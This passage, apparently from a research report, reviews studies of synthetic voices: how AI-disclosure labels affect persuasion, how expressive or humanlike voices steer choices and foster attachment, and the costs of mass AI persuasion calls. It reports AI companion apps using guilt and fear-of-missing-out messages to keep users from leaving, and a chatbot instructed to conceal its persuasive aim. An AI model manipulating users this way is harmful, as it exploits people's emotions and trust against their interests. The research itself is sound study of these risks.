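Disclosure had a much smaller negative effect in a larger experiment with a different kind of request. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform, to receive calls from one of six versions of a voice bot, which asked whether they were free to carry a particular load. One version said in its greeting that it was an AI. Others used interjections such as "well", filler words such as "that, uh", or both, and another combined these habits with the disclosure.

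The table shows the main results as percentage-point differences from a plain bot that used neither disclosure nor fillers. About 85 percent of drivers responded to the plain bot, and about 35 percent showed an intention to take the load.

| Version of the bot | Drivers who responded | Drivers who intended to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
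| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* explains that drivers who heard the disclosure were more likely to hang up. Yet about as many drivers as before wanted the work. Both outcomes were measured across the same 10,703 drivers, so the figure for intentions includes those who hung up. Most of the drivers who hung up because of the disclosure would probably have turned down the load anyway. The margin of error on intentions is about 3 points either way, so there could have been a small loss, but not one as large as in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

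The researchers suggest that human-sounding speech may counteract the effect of disclosure, but it did so only partly. Among bots that used both interjections and fillers, the disclosed version had a response rate 5.5 points lower than the undisclosed one. That drop was about half as large as the plain bot's, and the gain in responses from using fillers made up for it.

The wording of the disclosure may have weakened it. In the sample calls from Xu and colleagues' *Online Appendix*, the bot first calls itself "an AI customer service from YunYou Logistics." After the driver replies, it continues with the line used in the undisclosed version, "I am the dispatcher from YunYou Logistics." Some drivers may have been unsure whether they were talking to a bot or a person, especially if the voice also hesitated like a person. A company can thus accurately disclose that its caller is an AI while giving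 it mannerisms that suggest a human.

### Labels on written arguments

Labels have much less effect on how persuasive written political messages are. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans to read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing.

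Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so the label could have removed at most about 18 percent of the effect. The effect was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80), which was also not a significant difference. The labels didn't significantly change how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

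Of the readers who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it. Without a label, 31 percent thought an AI had written the message, 39 percent thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. The label therefore changed many readers' beliefs about the author without changing their view of the policy. Among older readers, however, the AI label lowered the message's effect by about 3 points compared with the human label.

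The researchers chose obscure policies on which people had weak opinions, which should have made any effect of the label easier to find. But the messages relied on facts and expert endorsements, which a reader can judge without knowing much about the author. A personal story might become less persuasive once the reader learns that it didn't happen to anyone. The label also described the AI as an expert, which a legally required notice probably wouldn't do.

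Labels can still damage the source's reputation. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether or not disclosure was voluntary. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that an AI label made information seem less accurate but had limited wider effects. In one experiment covered by the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), readers judged identical arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. In another, readers thought an AI adviser less competent but rated the advice just as good and were just as willing to use it. In studies of recorded voices, listeners also often prefer a human speaker without being more persuaded by one.

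### Why the same label costs sales but not agreement

Luo and colleagues' customers could hang up, while Gallegos and colleagues' participants had agreed to take a survey and read the whole message. A customer who ends a call early misses most of the sales pitch, so disclosure can reduce sales without making the pitch less convincing to people who hear it. The truck driver results fit this explanation well, because disclosure reduced responses but not interest in the work. The sales call results fit less well. Luo and colleagues' result held after they accounted for hang-ups, so customers who stayed on the line must also have bought less.

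In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested AI labels in live written conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without a label, the chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label before and during the chat, it moved them by 13.1 points. The two effects were equivalent within the 3.7-point margin the researchers had set in advance, so an AI label doesn't reduce persuasion just because the conversation is live.

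The kind of request may matter more. A reader can accept an argument without risking anything, but a customer who buys a financial product has to trust the seller's knowledge and promises. Luo and colleagues' customers doubted the disclosed bot's knowledge in particular. But a commercial motive alone doesn't explain the result. In the investment game that used clones of players' own voices, learning that the partner was an AI made no overall difference to how many people staked their money. And in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an AI shopping assistant steered people towards certain products even when they were told that it was promoting those products. Those shoppers had chosen products through a chat, whereas Luo and colleagues' customers received a sales call. People may use the disclosure as a polite excuse to end a call they never wanted.

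Timing can't account for the difference without one of these other explanations. Readers in Gallegos and colleagues' study saw the label with the message, before giving their final opinion, and the label made no difference. Early disclosure probably does harm only when it lets people leave or stop paying attention. In Luo and colleagues' study, customers who got the later disclosures had already heard the offer, so they could judge it before the label put them off.

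A label also can't have much effect on people who already know they are dealing with AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30 percent of those who hadn't seen a label remembered seeing one. Many of Gallegos and colleagues' readers did learn something new from the label, so prior knowledge can't explain that study's result. More than half of the radio listeners who heard Crowd React Media's AI voice took it for human, so they would have learned something from a label, which suggests that AI labels matter more for voices than for chatbots.

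The sales experiment is also the oldest of these studies. In 2019, customers may have been shocked to learn that a fluent caller was a bot. Even then, customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly, so the loss may be smaller now. But people who have since received many unwanted AI calls might react more strongly. Only a new experiment could show which effect is larger.

Telling people what the AI is trying to do has a clearer effect than telling them that it is an AI. A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points, about half as much. They also argued back more and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. The notice combined the chatbot's aim, its method and the order to conceal them, so the experiment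 can't show which part mattered most. Nobody in the experiment heard a voice, but the result suggests that in a spoken disclosure, explaining what the AI is trying to do may be more useful than saying that it is an AI.

### Labels on advertisements, radio and podcasts

When Studio Resonate and CloudArmy tested advertisements without warning listeners about AI, those with human voices scored 23 percent higher on trust than those with synthetic voices. In a follow-up, the companies told listeners to expect AI voices, although many of the advertisements used human ones. Trust fell by 27 percent, and the drop was as large for human voices as for synthetic ones, according to ContentGrip.

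The fall for human voices must come from what listeners believed, since the voices sounded the same as before. Listeners could tell human from synthetic voices only about half the time, no better than guessing, although 60 percent were confident they could, so they had little besides the warning to judge by. But the warning covered a series of advertisements and may have made people suspicious of everything they heard. A label on a single voice might do less harm. The published percentages are also relative, with no baseline scores or margins of error, so the real size of the change is unclear.

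Crowd React Media had radio listeners rate a clip voiced by either a human actor or an AI, then told them which they had heard. The two voices had scored almost equally before the disclosure. Afterwards, 48 percent of those who had heard the actor viewed the clip more favourably and 4 percent less favourably, according to Radio Ink. Among those who had heard the AI, 25 percent viewed it more favourably and 20 percent less favourably. On balance, the disclosure considerably improved opinions of the human clip but made little difference to opinions of the AI one.

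The same listeners predicted a harsher reaction. In the full sample, 33 percent said they would like a station less if they knew it used AI voices, and 21 percent said they would like it more. The two questions differ, because a person can admire a convincing clip and still object to a station that replaces its presenters. One listener who had heard the AI wrote, "It feels like the station is lying to listeners", but some others were impressed by the voice's quality.

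A small podcast experiment found the opposite tendency from the advertising study. In *Voices of Authority?!* (2026), 60 people heard the same five-and-a-half-minute discussion about the use of AI-generated videos in universities. Google's NotebookLM had generated the discussion from an academic text, with two synthetic hosts. Listeners who knew the hosts were synthetic tended to rate them as more trustworthy and more expert than listeners who had not been told. The only significant difference was that the informed listeners felt less need to check the facts (p = .0386).

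That result could easily be chance. The researchers compared at least four outcomes, and four independent comparisons would produce at least one false positive about 19 percent of the time. The participants came from the personal networks of two students, and 52 of the 60 called themselves highly or very highly familiar with generative AI. Listeners in the other group may also have guessed that the hosts were synthetic, which would have made the two groups more alike.

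If both results are real, the subject may explain the difference. People who think of machines as accurate but cold should trust a synthetic voice more when it explains research and less when it tries to make a brand appealing. The podcast was also about AI, and listeners might expect an AI to know that subject well. If so, a disclosure meant to protect listeners made them less careful. Software that turns documents into conversations can make mistakes, and podcast listeners have no footnotes to check.

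### Putting the label into the sound

Someone who answers a phone call or listens to a podcast while driving may never see a written label. A label in the audio could be an opening statement, a repeated tone or a deliberately robotic voice.

The simplest form of disclosure is an opening statement, which companies already use. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field experiment with AI sales agents, both agents identified themselves as AI in the greeting and again whenever a customer asked. The study therefore measures how well disclosed agents sell, but it can't show how much disclosure reduced their sales. An opening statement can be specific, naming the company that is calling and what it wants. But listeners hear it only once, so a person who joins a broadcast late or hears a short extract on social media misses it. It also has to be short, because a 100-word notice that takes moments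 to skim on a screen would last 40 seconds at an ordinary speaking pace.

A tone that sounds every few seconds would reach people who joined late and still be heard in most extracts. But people would have to learn what the tone means, so it would work only if many companies used the same one. It could also mask words or irritate listeners, and anyone with editing software might be able to remove it. A fair test would compare the tone with an equally frequent sound that had no stated meaning. Otherwise, a fall in trust might come from the interruption rather than the disclosure.

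Listeners can hear that a robotic voice is synthetic without an explanation, even in a short extract. Software can produce a robotic voice by multiplying the speech signal by a steady low tone, which gives the buzzing sound of old film robots. The disadvantage is that the effect changes how the voice sounds as well as what listeners believe about it. Schreibelmayr and Mara's listeners, for example, found Amazon's "Vicki" eerier and less pleasant with a metallic echo. A robotic effect might also reduce the clarity that makes cloned voices easy to understand in noise, which would hurt people who depend on synthetic speech.

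An opening statement, a tone and a robotic voice would probably affect persuasion in different ways. An opening statement gives people a reason to hang up before they hear anything else. A tone or a robotic voice reminds those who stay that the speaker is synthetic, including any who would have forgotten an opening statement by the end of a long call. An experiment could separate these effects by recording how many people hang up and measuring the opinions of everyone called, including those who hang up. Testing each sound with and without a spoken explanation would show how much of the effect came from the sound alone.

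### Whether labels make unlabelled voices more believable

If honest companies label their synthetic voices, listeners may assume that any unlabeled voice is human. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* raises a similar concern about text, that labels might increase trust in unlabeled content that is inaccurate. Psychologists who study warnings on news headlines call this the implied truth effect.

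When only some synthetic voices are labelled, assuming that an unlabelled voice is human can be reasonable but still dangerous. Suppose that 50 of every 100 calls use a synthetic voice and 40 of those 50 carry a label. Without labels, a listener who couldn't hear any difference would have to treat each call as 50 percent likely to be synthetic. With labels, only 10 of the 60 unlabelled calls are synthetic, so the likelihood for an unlabelled call falls to about 17 percent. Listeners are right, on average, to be less suspicious of unlabelled calls. But fraudsters have the strongest reason to leave off the label, so their calls would be among the 10 that benefit from the reduced suspicion.

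Labels could also make people suspicious of every voice. In Studio Resonate's study, listeners trusted human voices less if they had heard a general warning about AI, and in Lavan and colleagues' study, listeners doubted human recordings more often when the recordings were mixed with convincing clones. Whether labels raise or lower trust in unlabelled voices may depend on how reliable listeners think the labels are. A missing label is good evidence of a human speaker for listeners who believe that nearly all synthetic voices are labelled, but not for those who have learned only that synthetic voices are common.

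The audio experiments from 2025 and 2026 don't show whether labeling some synthetic voices changes how much listeners believe the unlabeled ones. Studio Resonate gave one warning for a whole series of advertisements, Crowd React Media disclosed the synthetic voices after collecting ratings, and each listener in the podcast experiment heard only one recording. A test would need two groups that heard the same mixture of voices, with some of the synthetic voices labeled for only one group. Researchers would then compare how much each group believed the synthetic voices that were unlabeled for both.

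Erscoi and Kinnunen come closest to testing this, though they randomly assigned a "verified source" label rather than one identifying the voice as synthetic. If listeners had relied on the label, they should have marked less of the synthetic speech as artificial when it was present. They marked about 3 percentage points less, but the difference was not significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1 point more to 7 points less. The experiment may understate the effect of such labels in daily life because its listeners, unlike someone answering the phone, were told to listen for artificial speech and could replay each clip as often as they liked.

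## Emotional expression and attachment in voice assistants

People who know that an assistant is an AI may still respond to how it sounds. Voice assistants can now sound amused, concerned or sure of themselves, and many people talk to them every day. In short experiments, a change in delivery sometimes changed which option people picked. There is less evidence about repeated use. The largest trial to compare assistants' voices over several weeks found small differences between voices, most of which could be due to chance.

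### How delivery adds to the words

Suppose an assistant tells a driver, "The repair should cost about $200." Its delivery can change how the driver understands this, even though the words stay the same. The assistant sounds sure of the price if its voice is firm and steady, but sounds like it is guessing if it speaks slowly and its pitch rises at the end. A warm tone might make the driver less willing to argue, and heavy stress on "repair" would hint at other costs to come.

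A human speaker's tone of voice gives some information about how they feel, because most people struggle to hide their nerves or fake delight for long. A developer, however, can give a synthetic voice any tone, regardless of how reliable the answer is. An assistant that always sounded sure would mislead people. If it sounded unsure whenever its answer was likely to be wrong, people could better decide when to check.

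A synthetic voice can also adjust its prosody to what the user already knows. Speakers normally stress new information and put less stress on what the listener has just heard, which DECtalk could not do. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) compared text, a standard synthetic voice and a voice whose prosody matched what the user knew, in an experiment where 212 people interacted with an agent that recommended a camera. The matched voice gave people a better opinion of the brand than text did, apparently because it seemed more human and personal.

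This result concerns ratings, not purchases. Any advantage over text could partly reflect a benefit of hearing speech at all, so only a comparison with the standard voice can isolate the effect of prosody. With about 70 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only medium-sized or larger differences (d of about 0.5 or more).

Making a synthetic voice sound distressed has changed people's behaviour, at least slightly. In three studies, researchers used a software setting to make an AI agent's voice tremble. People thought the agent was more vulnerable, felt more concern and became more willing to donate to charity. In a large field experiment with online charity advertisements, the trembling voice also attracted more clicks, though a click need not lead to a donation.

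*The empathic voice penalty* reports that messages seemed less empathetic when spoken than when written, whether they came from a person or an AI. Inzlicht (2026), in *Voice Can Help and Hurt AI Empathy*, concludes that the effect depends on the context.

### Voices as dark patterns

A dark pattern is a design that steers users towards choices that benefit a company at the users' expense, such as a cookie notice with a bright "accept" button and a faint "reject" one. *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making* (Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva, 2024) tested whether a more natural voice could steer people in the same way. In the main condition, 73 people chose the more appealing meal from each of four pairs, with one meal described by an older concatenative voice and the other by a neural voice.

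People picked the neural voice's meal more often (p = .033), which the researchers call a small-to-medium effect. Judging by the reported figures, their test seems to have counted each person twice, once for choices favouring the neural voice and once for choices against it. Counting each person once gives a p-value of about .07, so the evidence is only suggestive. The choices were also hypothetical.

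Participants ranked the voice last among seven possible influences on their choices, below ingredients and health, and those who rated it as more important did not pick the neural voice's meals significantly more often. Dubiel and colleagues see a potential dark pattern here because people can't guard against an influence they don't notice. However, the older voice spoke only 100 words a minute, compared with 150 and 180 for the two neural voices. A separate group of 50 listeners also found it harder to understand, so participants may have preferred the meals they heard more clearly.

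*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* reports much larger shifts. Thirty-six young Chinese adults used a mock shopping site and a mock question-answering service, both with synthetic female voices. In some tasks, the researchers wanted them to pick a particular option. On the shopping site, 2.9 percent chose that product when a neutral voice presented it, compared with 35.3 percent for an authoritative voice and 61.7 percent for an exaggerated version of the authoritative voice. In the question-answering task, an authoritative voice raised the share choosing a false answer from 22.7 to 77.3 percent.

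The researchers report the largest change as an increase of 2,027.6 percent, but the shopping percentages correspond to 1, 12 and 21 choices out of 34. A relative increase calculated from a single choice is almost meaningless. The absolute change is still large, though the choices cost participants nothing. The target may also have drawn attention because it sounded different from the alternatives, in which case any unusual voice might have had a similar effect.

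Ratings of single messages changed much less, and expressive voices sometimes lowered trust. An emotional voice raised people's intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76 on a seven-point scale, but exaggerating the emotion removed most of the gain. When people judged false information, a friendly voice lowered their trust from 4.91 to 4.42, and an urgent one lowered it from 4.78 to 3.85. One participant said that overly friendly voices sounded like sales pitches. A slight influence can decide a choice between similar products, but a change of tone may not be enough to make someone believe a claim.

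Designers may also struggle to predict how a voice will affect users. Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) studied spoken requests for permission in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*. Changing how fast a voice said "Accept" and "Decline" shifted decisions towards acceptance, but the effect was less controllable than the researchers had predicted. People were also less likely to grant permission when they heard the request.

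Most assistants read every option in one voice, so people rarely face the choice between voices that Dubiel and colleagues tested. An expressive assistant could still read a favoured option with more energy than the rest. Dubiel and colleagues also imagine a company transferring customers to a less appealing voice when they want to cancel a subscription.

### Enjoyment, perceived risk and obedience

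Enjoying a voice could make people less careful. The University of Kansas's *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports that humanlike voice qualities made assistants more enjoyable to use, and that this enjoyment lowered both the security risk users perceived and their intention to stop using the assistant. The study measured perceptions and intentions, so it doesn't show that anyone shared more private information. A user who worries less loses nothing if the assistant is secure. The danger is that a pleasant voice seems to affect how safe people feel, even though it provides no evidence about how a company stores recordings.

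Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In the first, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answers and could then change their own. The more humanlike they rated the AI, the less often they changed their answers. That result did not depend on a voice, but it is another reason not to treat how much people like an agent as a measure of its influence.

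### Four weeks of daily conversations

Experiments that last a few minutes can't show whether people become attached to an assistant. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) explains such bonds with attachment theory, according to which people bond with partners who seem safe and reliable. An AI companion is available at any hour, costs little or nothing, and never seems annoyed by frequent contact. A voice might strengthen the bond by making the companion seem more like a person.

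*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 981 adults. Seven of the researchers worked at MIT and four at OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more responsive and expressive. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

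Emotional dependence covered distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences. The table compares the two voices with text at the end of the trial, after adjusting for participants' earlier scores and the time they spent. A negative number means the voice had a better result than text.

| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
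|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | – | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The voices therefore did slightly better than text for the same amount of use. The largest difference was still small, at about 0.16 standard deviations, and was in dependence on the engaging voice. Dependence was also low to begin with, averaging 1.45 after the first week.

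People who used the assistant longer each day did worse in every group. Each additional standard deviation of daily use (roughly 2.7 minutes, judging from the published comparisons) was associated with 0.03 points more loneliness, 0.11 points more dependence, 0.04 points more problematic use, and less time with other people. The neutral voice's advantage over text shrank with longer use. By the published estimates, the neutral voice led to more problematic use than text when people used it for more than about eight minutes a day.

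But these results are less secure than they look, because the main regression appears to count each person five times. It has 4,896 degrees of freedom, a figure that depends on the number of observations, and with 981 people it should have about 970. Counting each person five times would make the margins of error too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. After a correction for this, the engaging voice's advantage in dependence is still significant, and its advantage in problematic use is barely significant. The neutral voice's benefits could be due to chance, and so could the harm from using it for long periods. Fang and colleagues also ran a weekly analysis that allowed for repeated measurements and found no significant effect of voice on any outcome.

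More time spent talking to the chatbot is still linked to worse outcomes after the correction, but the researchers did not assign people to talk for longer, so the extra time may not have caused those outcomes. Someone going through a bad month may both feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot more.

Adjusting for time also hides any harm a voice could do by encouraging longer use. People with the engaging voice chose to talk for about 1.8 minutes a day longer than people using text. If longer use causes dependence at the rate above, the extra time would cancel about 0.07 of the engaging voice's 0.11-point advantage. A company that makes its assistant more pleasant might therefore reduce dependence for a given amount of use but also lead people to use it more.

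The trial may also have missed early effects. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so any effect a voice had in the first few days would already be in the starting scores. Nearly 70 percent of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, so the first week may have mattered most.

The trial had no group that avoided chatbots, so it can't show whether using one made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. Loneliness fell slightly during the four weeks, but holidays or the change of season could explain that.

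### Whether the sound mattered

Fang and colleagues created the two voice conditions by giving ChatGPT different instructions, which changed its words as well as its tone. Automated classifiers found empathy in about 47 percent of text replies, 43 percent of replies in the engaging voice and 29 percent of replies in the neutral voice. Failures to offer support were also more common with the neutral voice than with the engaging one. Any harm from long use of the neutral voice might therefore come from its words rather than its tone.

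Participants revealed more about themselves in writing than in speech, and they expressed about as much feeling to the neutral voice as to the engaging one. Fang and colleagues suggest that people can type private thoughts in public places where they wouldn't say them aloud. Another possibility is that readers imagine whatever voice they find most comfortable.

Each participant heard a randomly assigned male-sounding or female-sounding voice. In an exploratory analysis, those who heard a voice of the opposite gender ended up lonelier (by 0.17 points) and more dependent (by 0.16 points). These differences are larger than any in the table, but the researchers ran many such comparisons, and some would probably look large by chance.

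In a better experiment, the chatbot would write its replies as text, which software would then read aloud in a flat or an expressive voice. The conversations would still diverge as users reacted, but the chatbot would follow the same instructions with either voice.

### Newer research on companions

Newer studies examine companion apps, which are designed for friendship or romance, but mostly do not examine voice. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent three weeks either chatting with the companion Replika or doing a control activity. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. People assigned to use a companion may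 not react like those who seek one out, but the result weighs against the idea that companions are addictive for everyone.

The same paper describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to say goodbye. The manipulative messages, which included appeals to guilt and to the fear of missing out, kept people talking. These messages work through words, so they don't need an expressive voice. A hurt tone might make them harder to ignore, as the trembling voice did for charity appeals, but it might also sound absurd.

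*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with people. Fang and colleagues also found a link between heavy use and less socialising in their trial. The prediction doesn't show that companionship causes the decline, because people who are already losing touch with friends have more reason to turn to an AI companion.

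### What developers measure

OpenAI saw signs of attachment before these trials, noting in its 2024 safety report on GPT-4o that users spoke of bonds with the model. It also blocked erotic and violent speech, partly because such content might be "more evocative or harmful" when spoken than when written. But the filter checked transcripts, and most of the safety tests scored only the text of GPT-4o's replies, so a reply with harmless words and a seductive tone could pass.

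By July 2026, OpenAI was publishing scores for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on, or attachment to, an AI system. Higher scores mean safer replies. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares the scores of OpenAI's full-duplex models with those of the Advanced Voice Mode models they replaced.

| Test prompts | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
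|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written to be difficult | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Taken from real users | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

For the first row, OpenAI generated difficult prompts from its safety policies and converted them to speech. If the score is the share of acceptable replies, the main model's failures fell from 28 to 9 percent on these prompts but rose from 12 to 18 percent on recordings from users who had agreed to share them. The rise was not statistically significant, but it is somewhat surprising because OpenAI had built the test on real recordings around cases that the older models handled poorly, which should have favoured the new ones. The mini model, the default for free users, did not improve on real recordings.

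OpenAI suggests that real conversations are more ambiguous, have longer histories and include persistent attempts to steer the model. Attachment probably develops in conversations like these, so the second row may be the better guide to it. Neither row shows how often problems occur in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts for both.

OpenAI does not define the emotional-reliance category in the system card. In a typical prompt, a user might say that nobody else understands them. A safe reply would comfort the user without encouraging them to give up on other people. The score measures the quality of the model's replies, whereas Fang and colleagues measured users' dependence. A model could give a good reply to every test prompt and still attract users who talk to it for hours.

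The score is even less informative about persuasion, because the test involves no listeners whose opinions could change. A model that urges a lonely user to phone a friend would score well for emotional reliance, but it might then use the same warm voice to sell that user an expensive subscription. OpenAI did measure opinions in its 2024 test of GPT-4o's persuasiveness, when persuasion was one of four categories in its framework for severe risks. The GPT-Live card lists three categories, and persuasion isn't among them.

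### The case for expressive voices

Blind people who listen to a screen reader for hours have good reason to want an expressive voice. Prosody can mark a joke, a quotation or a change of speaker that a sighted reader would see on the page. People who need a device to speak for them may want to sound annoyed or affectionate, and a flat voice can make them seem cold. A rule against emotional synthetic voices would take away part of the meaning these users hear or convey.

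Comfort is also a benefit. Fang and colleagues' engaging voice responded with empathy more often than the neutral one, and people who were already dependent after the first week did better with it than with text. By the published estimates, someone who started at 3 on the five-point dependence scale would finish about 0.3 points lower with the engaging voice than with text, compared with only 0.06 points lower for someone who started at 1. This difference may be partly due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a neutral voice protects vulnerable people.

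The main objection is that a voice can inspire more trust than the system deserves. The London School of Economics quotes its researcher Dr Schmitt as arguing that users need "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches the system's reliability, in areas such as surgery and financial advice. For example, a soothing voice that suits a bedtime story could make a risky investment seem safe.

Developers could keep many of the benefits by limiting when an assistant's voice is expressive. Dubiel and colleagues recommend letting users adjust the voice and presenting competing options in an equally appealing voice. An assistant could then laugh at a joke or comfort a grieving user, but it would have to read "keep my subscription" and "cancel my subscription" in the same tone. An auditor could check this by comparing the pitch, pace and loudness of the two recordings.

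## Manipulation by voice at scale, and the safeguards

A synthetic voice that persuades less well than a person can still change more minds, because one operator can run thousands of calls at once and pay only for the minutes used. The same low price lets a fraudster call many people to find a few victims. In both cases, the number of people affected depends on how many answer and listen, which experiments don't measure because their participants are paid to listen.

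### A million calls, worked through

The number of minds that a calling campaign changes is the product of five terms:

lasting changes = calls placed × share answered × share who stay × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

OpenAI's 2024 experiment with live conversations found persuasive effects of 5.74 points for GPT-4o and 8.85 for human speakers. A week later, 0.82 and 1.78 points remained, respectively. The nearest figures on reach are for text messages. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 percent replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

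The example below uses borrowed figures for the share of people who answer (1.7 percent) and the share who stay (15 percent). It counts a one-point shift among 100 people as one changed mind, assumes that people treat human and AI callers alike, and does not account for the law. People may well pick up a ringing phone more often than they answer a text, so the 1.7 percent figure could be several times too low.

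| | AI callers | Human callers |
|---|---|---|
| Calls placed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Answered | 17,000 | 17,000 |
| Stayed for the conversation | 2,550 | 2,550 |
| Changed by the end of the call | 146 | 226 |
| Still changed a week later | 21 | 45 |

Estimating the costs requires more guesses. Suppose that software dials for both kinds of caller at 1 cent a call, that a full conversation lasts ten minutes, and that anyone else who answers hangs up after half a minute. Suppose also that the AI costs 10 cents a minute, with OpenAI's 5 cents for the voice and another 5 for the phone line and the model behind the voice, and that a human caller costs 50 cents a minute, or $30 an hour.

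| | AI callers | Human callers |
|---|---|---|
| Dialling | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Talking | $3,270 | $16,360 |
| Cost per mind changed by the end of the call | $91 | $117 |
| Cost per mind still changed a week later | $635 | $581 |

The AI is cheaper than a human caller when the effect is measured at the end of the call, but slightly more expensive when it is measured a week later. If dialling were free, the AI would still be cheaper after a week, at about $160 against $360. The two cost the same when each dial costs about 0.8 cents. Cheaper conversation saves much less when most of the money goes on calls that nobody answers. The ranking after a week is fragile because it rests on follow-up figures that OpenAI published without margins of error. If both effects faded at the same rate, the AI would stay cheaper.

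*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports a published estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that favours AI more clearly. They estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the price of reaching people, so AI saves a campaign about a quarter to a half.

The terms multiply, so doubling any of them doubles the result, but some could increase more than others. Only about one call in 390 becomes a conversation, whereas about one conversation in 120 produces a change that lasts a week. If the AI had the same lasting effect as a human speaker, the total would rise from 21 to 45, while increasing the share of people who answer from 1.7 to 17 percent would raise it to 209. No plausible improvement in a voice could increase the effect per conversation tenfold, because that would require more than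 half of all listeners to change their minds.

### Whether attention limits the danger

The case for alarm starts with experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat professional canvassers and elite debaters at written persuasion. In a 2023 post that Tadepalli quotes, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. A spoken AI would probably lose some of the advantage found in writing, but it could still scale up overnight. The million calls above involve only about 545 hours of talking, which 14 full-time callers could finish in a week. A hundred million such calls in the last week before an election would take more than 1,300 callers, whom few campaigns could recruit and train in time. Software could also speak to each voter in their own language.

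Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts the experimental results but doubts that they will translate into much influence. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting people's attention is difficult, and changing their existing views is harder still. He cites an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. Attitudes moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and conversations were 41 to 52 percent more effective than single messages. Tailoring the arguments to each person's attitudes and background added little, which weakens the popular fear that an AI caller could sway voters by using personal data to tailor its pitch to each one.

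Tadepalli asks why, if AI persuades so well, it is so hard to find it doing so outside the laboratory. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms, about 90 percent of it by Republicans, who lost badly. Polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing to the Republicans. Foreign governments have had little success either. When OpenAI first reported on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Tadepalli's explanation is that people in experiments volunteer their attention, often hold weak opinions on the subject, and trust the AI by default.

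The evidence about reach is more convincing than the evidence from the election result. Advertisements can't answer objections, so the failure of AI-made ones is weak evidence about a system that can. A party that lost badly might also have lost by more without them. At the rates in the worked example, a hundred million calls would leave about 2,100 people with changed minds, or 0.002 percent of those called. No poll could detect that, though it might decide a very close local race. If few people listen, one would expect no visible swing even if the AI persuades those who do. None of this evidence concerns voice calls.

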